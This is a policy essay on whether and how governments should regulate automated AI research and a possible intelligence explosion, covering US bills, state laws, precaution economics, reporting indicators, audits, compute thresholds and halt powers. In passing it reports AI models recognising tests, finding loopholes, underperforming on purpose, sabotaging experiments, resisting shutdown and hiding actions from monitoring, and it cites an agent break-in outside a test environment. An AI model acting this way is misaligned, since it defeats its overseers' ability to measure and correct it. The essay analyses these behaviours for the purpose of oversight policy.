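By early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. Several bills were in committee. Two of them included shutdown powers and had both Republican and Democratic sponsors, but Mother Jones reported in August that neither had come to a committee vote. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to start again.

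The White House has a framework for testing advanced models but had not published it by August. The White House describes participation as voluntary, but critics call the arrangement a licensing system in all but name, with unclear standards. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who later joined OpenAI, wrote in June that the government's shortage of technical experts was one of many reasons to doubt that it could soon produce a good safety standard.

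Binding American rules on AI therefore come mainly from the states. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the country's AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' similar laws as a de facto national standard.

That standard faces federal opposition. The National Law Review reports that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them. Congress could override them, though the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

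There are reasonable arguments for a single federal law. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, and an OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that the federal government has the resources and expertise to lead. But if Congress overrides the state laws before a federal agency has staff, test methods and access to the companies, there may be a period when nobody has the right to receive incident reports or internal-use summaries. If the agency took as long to prepare as Illinois has allowed for its audits, that period would last almost 18 months, slightly longer than the central estimate for a tenfold speed-up.

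The federal law might also cover less than the laws it replaced. Kwon and Casper found that one federal proposal could block a model's release but had no way to enforce its rules on models that never left the company. If a law like that overrode state laws, regulators would lose oversight of AI development inside companies, where an acceleration would begin.

Illinois law provides a safer way to move from state to federal rules. It lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, but only if the state finds that the federal rules on incident reports and audits are roughly as strict as its own. New York has a similar provision that covers only incident reports. Congress could use the same approach by letting state laws stand until a federal agency is ready to take over.

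## Whether to act early or wait for clearer evidence

A government that regulates automated AI research today has to write rules for an acceleration that nobody has observed. If it waits until it can observe one, it may have too little time left to act. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem for technology in general. Genus and Stirling quote his summary in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: while a technology is young and easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", and by the time people do know, "control has become costly and slow".

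A technology gets harder to control as people build businesses, jobs and habits around it, because they then resist changes to it. This has already begun with AI, given the trillions of dollars that companies have committed to it. An intelligence explosion would make control harder still, since AI systems might within months become too capable for anyone to restrain.

Collingridge thought technology could still be controlled, and he advised societies to choose technologies that are easy to correct and to keep several options open. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI is moving in the opposite direction, with a few companies building data-centre campuses that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

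*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that Collingridge's dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. Industrial democracies have controlled many risks well, including those of nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case. Nuclear plants are few, and technically competent organisations run them, so regulators can watch them closely. Societies also tend to manage risks well when the risks come from research rather than from products already in use, but they do worse with broad, poorly defined technological abilities. Automated AI research has features of both, since it happens inside a handful of companies before any product goes on sale, but nobody has a precise test for when it becomes dangerous.

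The article also describes how regulation often lags behind and then catches up. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they started cleaning them up. This approach counts as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

### How irreversible harm affects the timing

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a policy is worth adopting if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. In the 1970s, environmental economists showed that this rule can lead to the wrong choice when some harm is permanent and people expect to learn more later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) found that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict the activity that causes it. A country that leaves a valley wild this year can still build there next year, but once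 it builds, it can't restore the valley. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping such a choice open.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, applied this to cases where the irreversible mistake is a failure to act. Suppose pollution might push a lake past a point where its fish can't recover. If the authorities control the pollution and then learn that the lake was safe, they can lift the controls. If they do nothing and the lake passes that point, later controls won't bring the fish back. A temporary pause in AI research resembles the first mistake because developers can restart their experiments, while a permanent loss of control over AI resembles the second.

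But policies can be hard to undo too. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that economists who study investment developed a related concept for the value of postponing an expense. Pindyck (1998) considered both effects in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Lasting damage is a reason to act now. But if a policy requires spending that nobody can recover, such as on equipment that firms are forced to buy, that is a reason to wait, because the government might later learn that the damage was small.

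In Pindyck's basic model, a government without uncertainty should act as soon as the benefits of a policy equal its costs. If the harm per unit of pollution fluctuates unpredictably, the benefits have to exceed the costs by a factor of

γ ÷ (γ − 1)

where, if the harm has no upward or downward trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*i* ÷ σ²)

Here *i* is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value a future benefit than a present one, and σ measures how strongly the harm fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4% and fluctuations of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. If the fluctuations are 40%, the benefits have to be 3.7 times the costs.

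Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible environmental damage, which favours waiting. However, the harm in Pindyck's model changes continuously, so a government can watch it grow and step in. An intelligence explosion might be more like a tipping point, which Sims treats as a separate problem.

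Economics therefore provides no general rule that uncertainty justifies early action. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich (2012) consider the economic basis for such a rule weak because uncertainty also affects decisions in other ways. Uncertainty doesn't always justify waiting either. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay brings no benefit if further information can't resolve the uncertainty.

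### A simple model of the choice

A small model shows how much depends on whether the information arrives in time. It is only an illustration, and it uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that an intelligence explosion happens.
- L is the loss it causes if there are no controls.
- c is the cost of the controls.
- e is the share of the loss that the controls prevent.
- q is the chance that, if an explosion is coming, a clear warning arrives early enough for controls to work.

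A government that acts early always pays for the controls. Its expected cost, including the loss it fails to prevent, is

c + p(1 − e)L

A government that waits pays nothing if there is no explosion. If one is coming and the warning arrives in time, the government introduces the same controls then. If no warning arrives, it suffers the whole loss. Its expected cost is

pq × [c + (1 − e)L] + p(1 − q)L

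Acting early is cheaper when

c(1 − pq) < p(1 − q)eL

The left-hand side is what waiting saves, on average, by avoiding controls that turn out to be unnecessary or come without a warning. The right-hand side is the extra loss that waiting fails to prevent.

Suppose that an intelligence explosion has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, and that controls cost 1 and prevent 30% of the loss. If the chance of a timely warning is 50%, acting early adds 0.95 to the expected cost of controls and reduces the expected loss by 1.5, compared with waiting for the warning, so the government should act early. If the chance is 80%, acting early adds 0.92 to the expected cost but reduces the expected loss by only 0.6, so the government should wait. The break-even point is a 69% chance of a timely warning.

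The table shows how this break-even point changes with the chance of an explosion and the cost of the controls. Acting early is better if the chance of a timely warning is below the figure given.

| Chance of an explosion | Controls cost 0.1 | Controls cost 1 | Controls cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84% | Waiting is always better | Waiting is always better |
| 10% | 97% | 69% | Waiting is always better |
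| 50% | 99.7% | 97% | 80% |

Controls that impose very little burden are worth having early even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely and a warning would probably come, but burdensome controls are worth having early only if an explosion is fairly likely. Two people who agree about the chance of an explosion can therefore still disagree about regulation, because only one of them expects a warning or because they have different controls in mind.

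### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that early controls work as well as later ones. If lawmakers understand the problem poorly, early controls might prevent only 15% of the loss instead of 30%. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even chance of a timely warning falls from 69% to 17%, and the government should wait if the chance is higher than that. If the controls make AI development more dangerous, e is negative and early action is always worse than waiting.

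This also limits how far a huge possible loss can justify early action. If an explosion could destroy humanity, a loss of 100 is far too small. With a loss of 10,000, acting early is better unless the chance of a timely warning exceeds 99.7%. But even a loss that large doesn't justify a control if nobody can tell whether it would reduce the danger or increase it. In that case e is about zero, and multiplying zero by a larger loss still gives zero. People who want strong early rules need evidence both that the danger is large and that the rules would work.

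False alarms have the opposite effect because they reduce the money saved by waiting. If a government that waits also introduces controls in 30% of the cases where no explosion is coming, the break-even point rises from 69% to 78%.

The model also leaves out what people learn by using AI, because Fisher and Hanemann assume that new information arrives whatever the government decides. Much of what researchers know about AI agents comes from watching them work and fail, so a rule that stopped people from using agents would stop some of the learning. Amodei argues along these lines that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to study. If he is right, waiting made a later pause more valuable, though learning from failures is safe only while people can recover from them.

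### Whether a warning would come in time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced under Yoshua Bengio with help from more than 100 experts, calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report makes no policy recommendations. According to its projections, AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

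Waiting may not produce clearer evidence, because AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and they find loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed, and this could become more likely as models improve.

An acceleration could also be hard to recognise from outside. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, the former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball compares the public to someone on a pavement who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to a motor racing fan, but the bystander may notice only that both cars were very fast. Ball expects the automation of AI research to have no single recognisable starting date and to happen almost entirely out of public view.

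There are also reasons to expect some warning. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics or computer security, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Partial automation has already produced signs that outsiders can see, including METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. Developers have some reason to reveal how capable their models are, because they want to sell them or attract investors.

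Whether a warning comes in time also depends on how long the response takes. If a state needs eight weeks to pass a law and 18 months to prepare for audits, as Illinois did, it needs a warning almost 20 months ahead. If the law and the staff are already in place, a few months might be enough. This is the main reason Chan and colleagues want governments to make preparations in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They point out that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and warn that the opportunity to act may disappear once an explosion begins.

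A warning also has to convince the people in charge. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding very strong evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. It also describes such demands as a known way for industries to delay regulation, citing the disputes over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

The comparison with tobacco is useful but imperfect. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and cigarette companies disputed it. The evidence for an intelligence explosion is much weaker, and several AI companies are among those warning of it. Someone who asks for more proof in 2026 may therefore be responding to a real lack of evidence.

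Uncertainty can delay action even without deception. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on natural resources such as fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish people can safely catch, and those who profit from fishing press for the most optimistic estimate. Governments tend to accept it, which leads to overfishing. Ambiguous data about automated research could delay action in the same way, since the companies, their investors and their governments would all have reasons to prefer the interpretation that lets work continue.

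The events of 2026 are a partial test of how governments respond to warnings. Members of Congress introduced several bills soon after the Hugging Face break-in, and the heads of the largest AI companies then called for a slowdown, but Congress had passed nothing comprehensive by early December. This suggests that a warning may not be enough to produce a law, even when experts find it alarming. Congress might still act on clearer evidence, because a break-in by AI agents is not evidence that AI progress is about to accelerate.

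### Objections to early rules

Ball takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but opposes mandatory safety standards for now. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he says that automated research could bring anything from a sudden jump in the pace of AI progress, like the one that followed the first reasoning models, to an intelligence explosion. He thinks something in between is most likely. He objects that officials don't know how to write standards that would improve on what developers already do, and that trying would probably make safety and security worse. He adds that advanced AI will change which safeguards are technically possible and which ones people want, so standards written now might soon be obsolete.

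Definitions are a weak point, because a ban on recursive self-improvement could affect every frontier developer or none, depending on how it defines the term. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in July 2026, a change that would have been much harder for a legislature to make. Early rules can also miss their target. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, had no rules for general-purpose models.

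Supporters of early rules can reply that a law doesn't have to prescribe technical safeguards. California's and New York's laws mostly require companies to publish their own safety policies and follow them. Ball considers this flexibility partly a strength. Lawmakers also added the missing rules to the AI Act before passing it, so starting early gave them a text to correct, although the process took years.

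Regulation could also protect the leading companies. Ball warns that outside safety audits could become too expensive for new firms, and that auditors might join established companies in lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out. But the cost need not be high. By his estimate, public companies pay on average less than 0.1% of their revenue for financial audits. At 0.1%, Anthropic would have paid about $16 million in the first half of 2026, when it spent almost $9 billion on compute. AI audits might well cost more, because the methods are new. The state laws reduce the problem by applying their strictest duties only to large developers.

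A more serious danger is that a government could abuse its powers, for example by stopping a company's research to punish critics or help a favoured competitor. President Trump wrote in September that AI needs no guardrails except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Common Dreams reported. People who distrust this president or the next have good reason not to want AI companies to depend on presidential favour.

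However, an intelligence explosion could give a small group far more power than any regulator has. The executive can also intervene in AI without legislation. The White House, for example, was already developing its own framework for testing models. A law can limit officials' powers by specifying when they may use them and letting courts review their decisions. Reporting requirements are less open to abuse than powers to halt research, though officials could still misuse or leak trade secrets.

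Slowing AI progress would also delay its benefits. If faster progress would bring a medical treatment five years sooner, some patients will die because of a slowdown. Fear of one technology can also obscure the harm done by another, as happened with nuclear power. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the Chernobyl disaster will eventually have caused about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Fear of nuclear accidents probably caused deaths wherever it kept coal plants running.

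Some critics object that early regulation would delay medical advances. The usual reply is that those advances can still come later, but people can't recover from a permanent loss of control. That is true for humanity as a whole, though not for the patients who die in the meantime. How much weight their deaths should have depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the delay would reduce that likelihood. The objection applies mainly to pauses and bans, since a duty to report how much research AI does would delay medical progress very little.

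A slowdown in the United States could also let China catch up. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. If Chinese developers are about that far behind, the United States could lose its lead by pausing for six months. A government that expects AI to determine military power would be very reluctant to take that risk.

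Rivals would have less to copy during a pause, so they might catch up more slowly. Staying ahead also doesn't help if the leader can't control what it builds. Rivals could still get ahead, though, and these replies are weakest for a long pause by one country. The objection is weak against reporting and audit requirements, because companies could meet them without slowing their research much.

### The political opposition in the United States

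The most powerful opponents in Washington questioned whether the government should be involved at all. Trump dismissed the companies' calls for a slowdown on 14 September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Two weeks later he told reporters that technology executives would be careful because their companies were at stake, and would be "policing each other".

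His argument has some basis, since a company that causes a disaster may not survive it. But the company would bear only part of the harm, and it would keep much of the profit from winning the race. In the race model described earlier, even teams that want to avoid a disaster cut their precautions. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, a paper on the economics of precaution, explains why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. This also answers Trump's question, since a company may want a rule that slows its rivals as much as itself.

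Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House, said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. In another interview that month, he argued that Congress is "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier". Common Dreams reported that by the end of September he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary.

Johnson is right that Congress lacks expertise, and this is a good reason for it not to write detailed technical standards. It is a weaker reason not to hire experts or require companies to disclose what they know, because Congress will otherwise know just as little when it faces a more urgent decision. The people Johnson considers better qualified were also among those asking for rules.

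Republicans were divided over this position. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the Frontier Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan in July. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz to revise an AI safety bill from 2023. Common Dreams reports that several polls found public support for guardrails. But Trump can veto legislation until his term ends in January 2029, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, ten months before his term ends.

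### Gathering evidence first and adding controls later

Many people on both sides accept a compromise in which governments introduce cheap measures now to gather evidence, and prepare stronger ones that take effect if a trigger is met. Suppose that, in the simple model, reporting duties raise the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 80%, with a 10% chance of an explosion and the other numbers as before. The expected cost of waiting falls from 8.55 to 7.68, plus the cost of reporting. Introducing full controls early has an expected cost of 8. Reporting followed by controls is therefore the best of these policies if reporting costs less than 0.32, about a third of the cost of the controls.

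Casper and colleagues criticise evidence-based policy and reach a similar conclusion. They argue that governments that want evidence should first use regulation to help people identify and study the risks, and discuss 15 ways to do this. They judge that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, also calls for more transparency and reporting from frontier developers.

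Ball supports part of this approach, although he opposes safety standards. He compares current transparency laws to a rule that makes companies publish their accounts but provides no auditors. Within 24 hours of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a campaign group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law. No trusted institution could settle the matter, so people argued about it online. Ball wants independent experts to check whether developers keep their promises, and he expected the time to be right for this within a year or two. He disclosed two related interests, an unpaid role advising an institute for AI verification and a small shareholding in an AI insurance start-up.

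Ball agrees with Chan and colleagues that outsiders should verify what happens inside the companies, but they disagree about what should follow. Ball would have private organisations do the checking under federal oversight, perhaps at insurers' demand, and would let technologists lead on standards. Chan and colleagues want governments also to develop ways to slow or constrain automated research. The Frontier Act combines the two approaches. The government would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

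The compromise could fail in several ways. Ball himself worries that the checks might become a formality, or that the industry might capture the organisations that carry them out. Companies might also comply with reporting rules while everyone argues about what the reports mean, as in the fisheries example. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand helps limit these arguments, because lawmakers have to decide what evidence would be enough before they know whom the decision will hurt.

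But companies and governments can abandon the trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause shortly before it might have had to keep it, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting order after 15 months. Congress could also repeal a trigger set in law, although that takes more votes than changing a company policy or revoking an executive order.

The case for the compromise also depends on how much reporting would improve the chance of a timely warning. If reporting raised that chance from 50% to only 60%, the expected cost in the example would be 8.26 plus the cost of the reporting, and a government would do better to introduce the full controls immediately.

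## How early controls would work

The lightest of these controls is a duty to report how much research AI systems do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 indicators that companies could track. Some show how far automation has gone, such as the number of human researchers. Others show whether people still control the research, such as the list of actions that AI systems may take without approval. The paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting and names four promising indicators for it. The last column of the table illustrates how a company could distort each of the four to look less automated than it is.

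| Indicator | What an increase could mean | How a company could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute as a share of research spending | Chips are replacing staff | Move other costs into the research budget |
| Compute for running AI systems inside the company | More AI researchers are at work | Label research agents as product testing |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a training run | People are handing over judgement | Have a manager approve AI decisions without reading them |
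| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment | The research needs closer oversight | Define an attempt narrowly, or search less carefully |

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff, so compute makes up 75% of the total. The next year it spends $12 billion on compute and still $2 billion on staff, and the share rises to 86%. If it also counts $2 billion of payments to data suppliers as research spending, it can report 75% again. The indicator can also mislead in the other direction, because a company that runs larger experiments will show a rising share without automating anything.

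Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together. If AI systems take part in more high-stakes decisions and their work contains more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone. Several indicators are also harder to fake than one. A company that labels its research agents' work as product testing would still have to explain why testing suddenly needs so much compute.

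A reporting law could also give companies a reason to deliberately score badly on tests of research ability, if high scores brought in inspectors. At present they have a commercial reason to do the opposite, publishing strong results and leaving out weak ones.

The federal bill closest to this idea is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to track how well AI systems develop other AI systems. According to a summary from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, federal evaluators could request a company's own figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no person reviews. But this power would be part of the testing agreements that companies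 make with the government, and the summary mentions no penalty for refusing a request, so a company with something to hide could probably decline to take part.

### Outside evaluators and resident auditors

A reporting law relies on figures the company produces, so inspection by outsiders is a stronger control. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or that auditors work permanently inside certain companies. Their precedents are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

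Testing models before internal use would fill a gap in existing laws, which let a company use a model for AI research before any outsider has seen it. But if a laboratory were moving at ten times today's pace, a six-week evaluation would delay work equal to more than a year's progress at today's pace. The evaluation would then limit how fast the research could go, and the company would press the evaluators to hurry.

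Resident auditors could follow changes as they happen instead of stopping the work at fixed points. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work for AI companies or might want to. Auditors who spend years in one laboratory may also come to share its view of which risks are acceptable.

Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would put independent auditors in every frontier laboratory and have them report directly to a new federal agency, according to Stan (2026) in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act would rely on government-licensed private organisations. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers by what they have built, earned and spent.

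| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model it releases, and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that also covers internal use, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does |
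| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices are good enough |

The top tier includes a judgement that Illinois's audits lack. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

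Under the bill's unusual definition, a company's precautions are "good enough" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. To use invented numbers, a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion, so a model with expected benefits of $200 billion would pass. A verifier could therefore accept more danger from a more useful model, and an AI system that can do AI research could be very useful.

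The company would also choose its own verifier. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, expects competition to raise standards, since no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might well want a lenient one. To discourage leniency, under the bill the government would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had found the problem and the company had ignored its advice. That threat works best where mistakes come to light often, and a verifier that underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe may keep a clean record for years.

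### Why a training-compute threshold can miss the acceleration

The Frontier Act and the state laws all use a threshold of 10^26 calculations of training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU uses a lower figure, 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Compute thresholds are popular because a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before the run starts, so nobody has to wait for test results to classify the model.

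But these thresholds measure the compute used to train a model, not its capabilities. If software efficiency triples each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 calculations using about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Soon afterwards, the required compute would fall below the EU's threshold too. In the central growth estimate, a fully automated laboratory makes its software about 500 times as efficient in 17 months. It could then match the original model with 2 × 10^23 calculations, a fiftieth of the EU's threshold.

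The rule would also measure the wrong activity in a software-driven explosion. It counts the computation used to train one model, while automated research consists largely of running AI systems and testing ideas in many small experiments. A laboratory could run millions of experiments without any of them coming near 10^26 operations. The Frontier Act does add any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to a model's total, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by dividing a large training run into stages.

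Today's leading companies would remain frontier developers under the bill, because each has already trained a model above the threshold. But the power to halt work applies to a "frontier model", so it might not cover a more capable successor that one of these companies trained from scratch with less compute.

Under the bill, an official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only lets the official raise it. King and the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* both point this out. King proposes letting the official move the threshold in either direction, and also covering any model that scores high enough on tests chosen by the Commerce Department.

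Tests follow capability more closely than compute does, but they have the weaknesses already described. A law that covered any model crossing either a compute threshold or a test threshold would be harder to evade than one that used only one of them.

### A trigger fixed in advance

A trigger requires a specific action when an indicator crosses a threshold. Suppose a law uses the pace of software progress as its indicator. Every month, a developer measures how much compute it needs to reach fixed test scores, and resident auditors check the result. If efficiency is improving more than twice as fast as it did in an agreed baseline period, the developer has one week to freeze the amount of compute its AI researchers use. It may increase that amount only after the auditors have tested its safeguards.

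Whether a twofold threshold is too high depends on how much time it leaves. In the central growth estimate, all the doublings after full automation would fit into about 19 months. When progress is twice as fast as at the start, every remaining doubling takes half as long as it would have, so half of the 19 months is left. More generally, progress reaches *s* times its original pace after

19 × (1 − 1/*s*) months

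The table uses this formula to show how long each threshold would leave before progress is ten times as fast. METR took 12 weeks to study Anthropic's speed-up, so the last column allows three months for measurement.

| Threshold | Months from full automation to threshold | Months left before a tenfold pace | Months left after measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the baseline | 6.3 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
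| 2 times | 9.5 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 times | 12.7 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 15.2 | 1.9 | None (a month too late) |

A fivefold threshold would be useless unless measurement became much faster. Monthly reports would help, and the need for faster measurement is one reason to have the auditors in place before anything happens.

A low threshold leaves more time but causes false alarms. The speed-up on Epoch AI's index in April 2024 would have crossed a 1.5-fold threshold, even though AI did very little AI research at the time. If a false alarm required a three-month stop to all research, it would affect about $3 billion of compute at Anthropic's spending rate in early 2026, though the company could use some of it to serve customers. After one or two such mistakes, Congress might well repeal the trigger.

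A law can reduce this problem by requiring more disruptive actions at higher thresholds. At 1.5 times the baseline, the company might have to report weekly and admit more auditors. At twice the baseline, it would freeze its automated workforce, and at three times, it would suspend all automated research.

Another remedy is for the trigger to also require that AI lead more than half of a company's research. With this second indicator, it would not have fired in 2024, or at Anthropic in August 2026, when Claude led 26%. But Anthropic's own models produced that figure, and a company could stay below half by having people sign off on more tasks.

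Lawmakers would also have to say what happens when the measurement is uncertain. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. With a twofold trigger, the company could continue if regulators used the low end of that range, but would have to freeze its automated workforce if they used the high end. The choice determines who bears the burden of proof, and it is much easier to make before anyone knows which company it will affect.

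### Limits on pace and orders to halt

A government could also directly limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, an option Chan and colleagues suggest considering. Suppose the limit is three doublings of software efficiency a year. At today's rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, a company makes about 2.7 a year and would stay under the limit. At ten times that rate, it would reach the limit in about six weeks and have to wait for the rest of the year.

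Capability would again be difficult to measure. A company near the limit could test its models carelessly, and a model that recognised the test could underperform without being told to. A model's ability could also jump suddenly in one dangerous field, such as hacking, without pushing its average score over the limit.

Regulators might find it easier to limit the compute that AI researchers use. But by the estimate given earlier, 1% of OpenAI's capacity for running models could support 200,000 AI researchers once they match human experts, so the limit would have to be very tight. It would also have to fall over time, because each time the software became twice as efficient to run, the same compute would support twice as many researchers.

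Any such limit can be enforced only if someone can stop the work. Chan and colleagues want governments to work with AI companies and data centre operators to develop ways to pause particular research workloads. An operator can cut off machines but may not know what its customers run on them. At a company like Anthropic, which runs its chips as one pool, the same machines may serve a hospital in the morning and run research agents at night. An order to halt only the research therefore depends on the company labelling its jobs honestly, unless inspectors can check the labels.

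Two of the bills in Congress include powers to halt. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists several safeguards against abuse:

- A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
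- Each order must state its reasons and what the company has to do to end it.
- The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
- Congress receives every order.

These safeguards address the fear that a president could use the power to punish a company. But the bill, much like the state laws, defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or damage that a single incident could cause. A laboratory whose progress is accelerating fast may not pose an identifiable danger of that kind. The order would also restrict only one developer, while its rivals could continue their work.

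The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its compute or returning to an earlier version. These requirements could give regulators the means to enforce a speed limit, though the bill doesn't set one.

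The department could not order a company to use these controls until an incident had occurred. Incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

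Incidents during "structured testing" don't count under the bill, so OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in was exempt because it began during hacking tests. The government could reply that a test is no longer structured once the agents have left the test environment. The bill also covers only companies that offer their AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify, and their duties would arguably extend to their unreleased models too. A laboratory that sold nothing and used its AI only to build better AI would not be covered.

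Both bills have larger fines than the state laws. A company that defied a halt would pay up to $10 million a day under the Frontier Act and up to $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fines would add about 20% or 40% to that spending. A company convinced that it was weeks from a decisive lead might pay the fines and keep going. The Frontier Act's criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably deter the company's executives more.

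The government already has some power to block a model. In the summer of 2026, Commerce Department export controls temporarily cut off access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But blocking access to a model does not stop its developer from using it for research.

### Bans

A ban applies before any indicator or incident appears, so its effect depends almost entirely on what it forbids. Khanna's bill would outlaw recursive self-improvement, along with any model that rewrites its basic goals or alters the mechanisms for confining it and switching it off. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and the new agency approves the activity, so it resembles a licensing system that starts with a refusal. The agency would also license the training and release of models. Employees who disabled safeguards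 or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

Khanna seems to define the target of the ban narrowly. He described it as AI that "can train itself" without people and said that nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. On that reading, the ban would not stop any current work. A company could also automate almost all its research, as long as a few people still took part in training.

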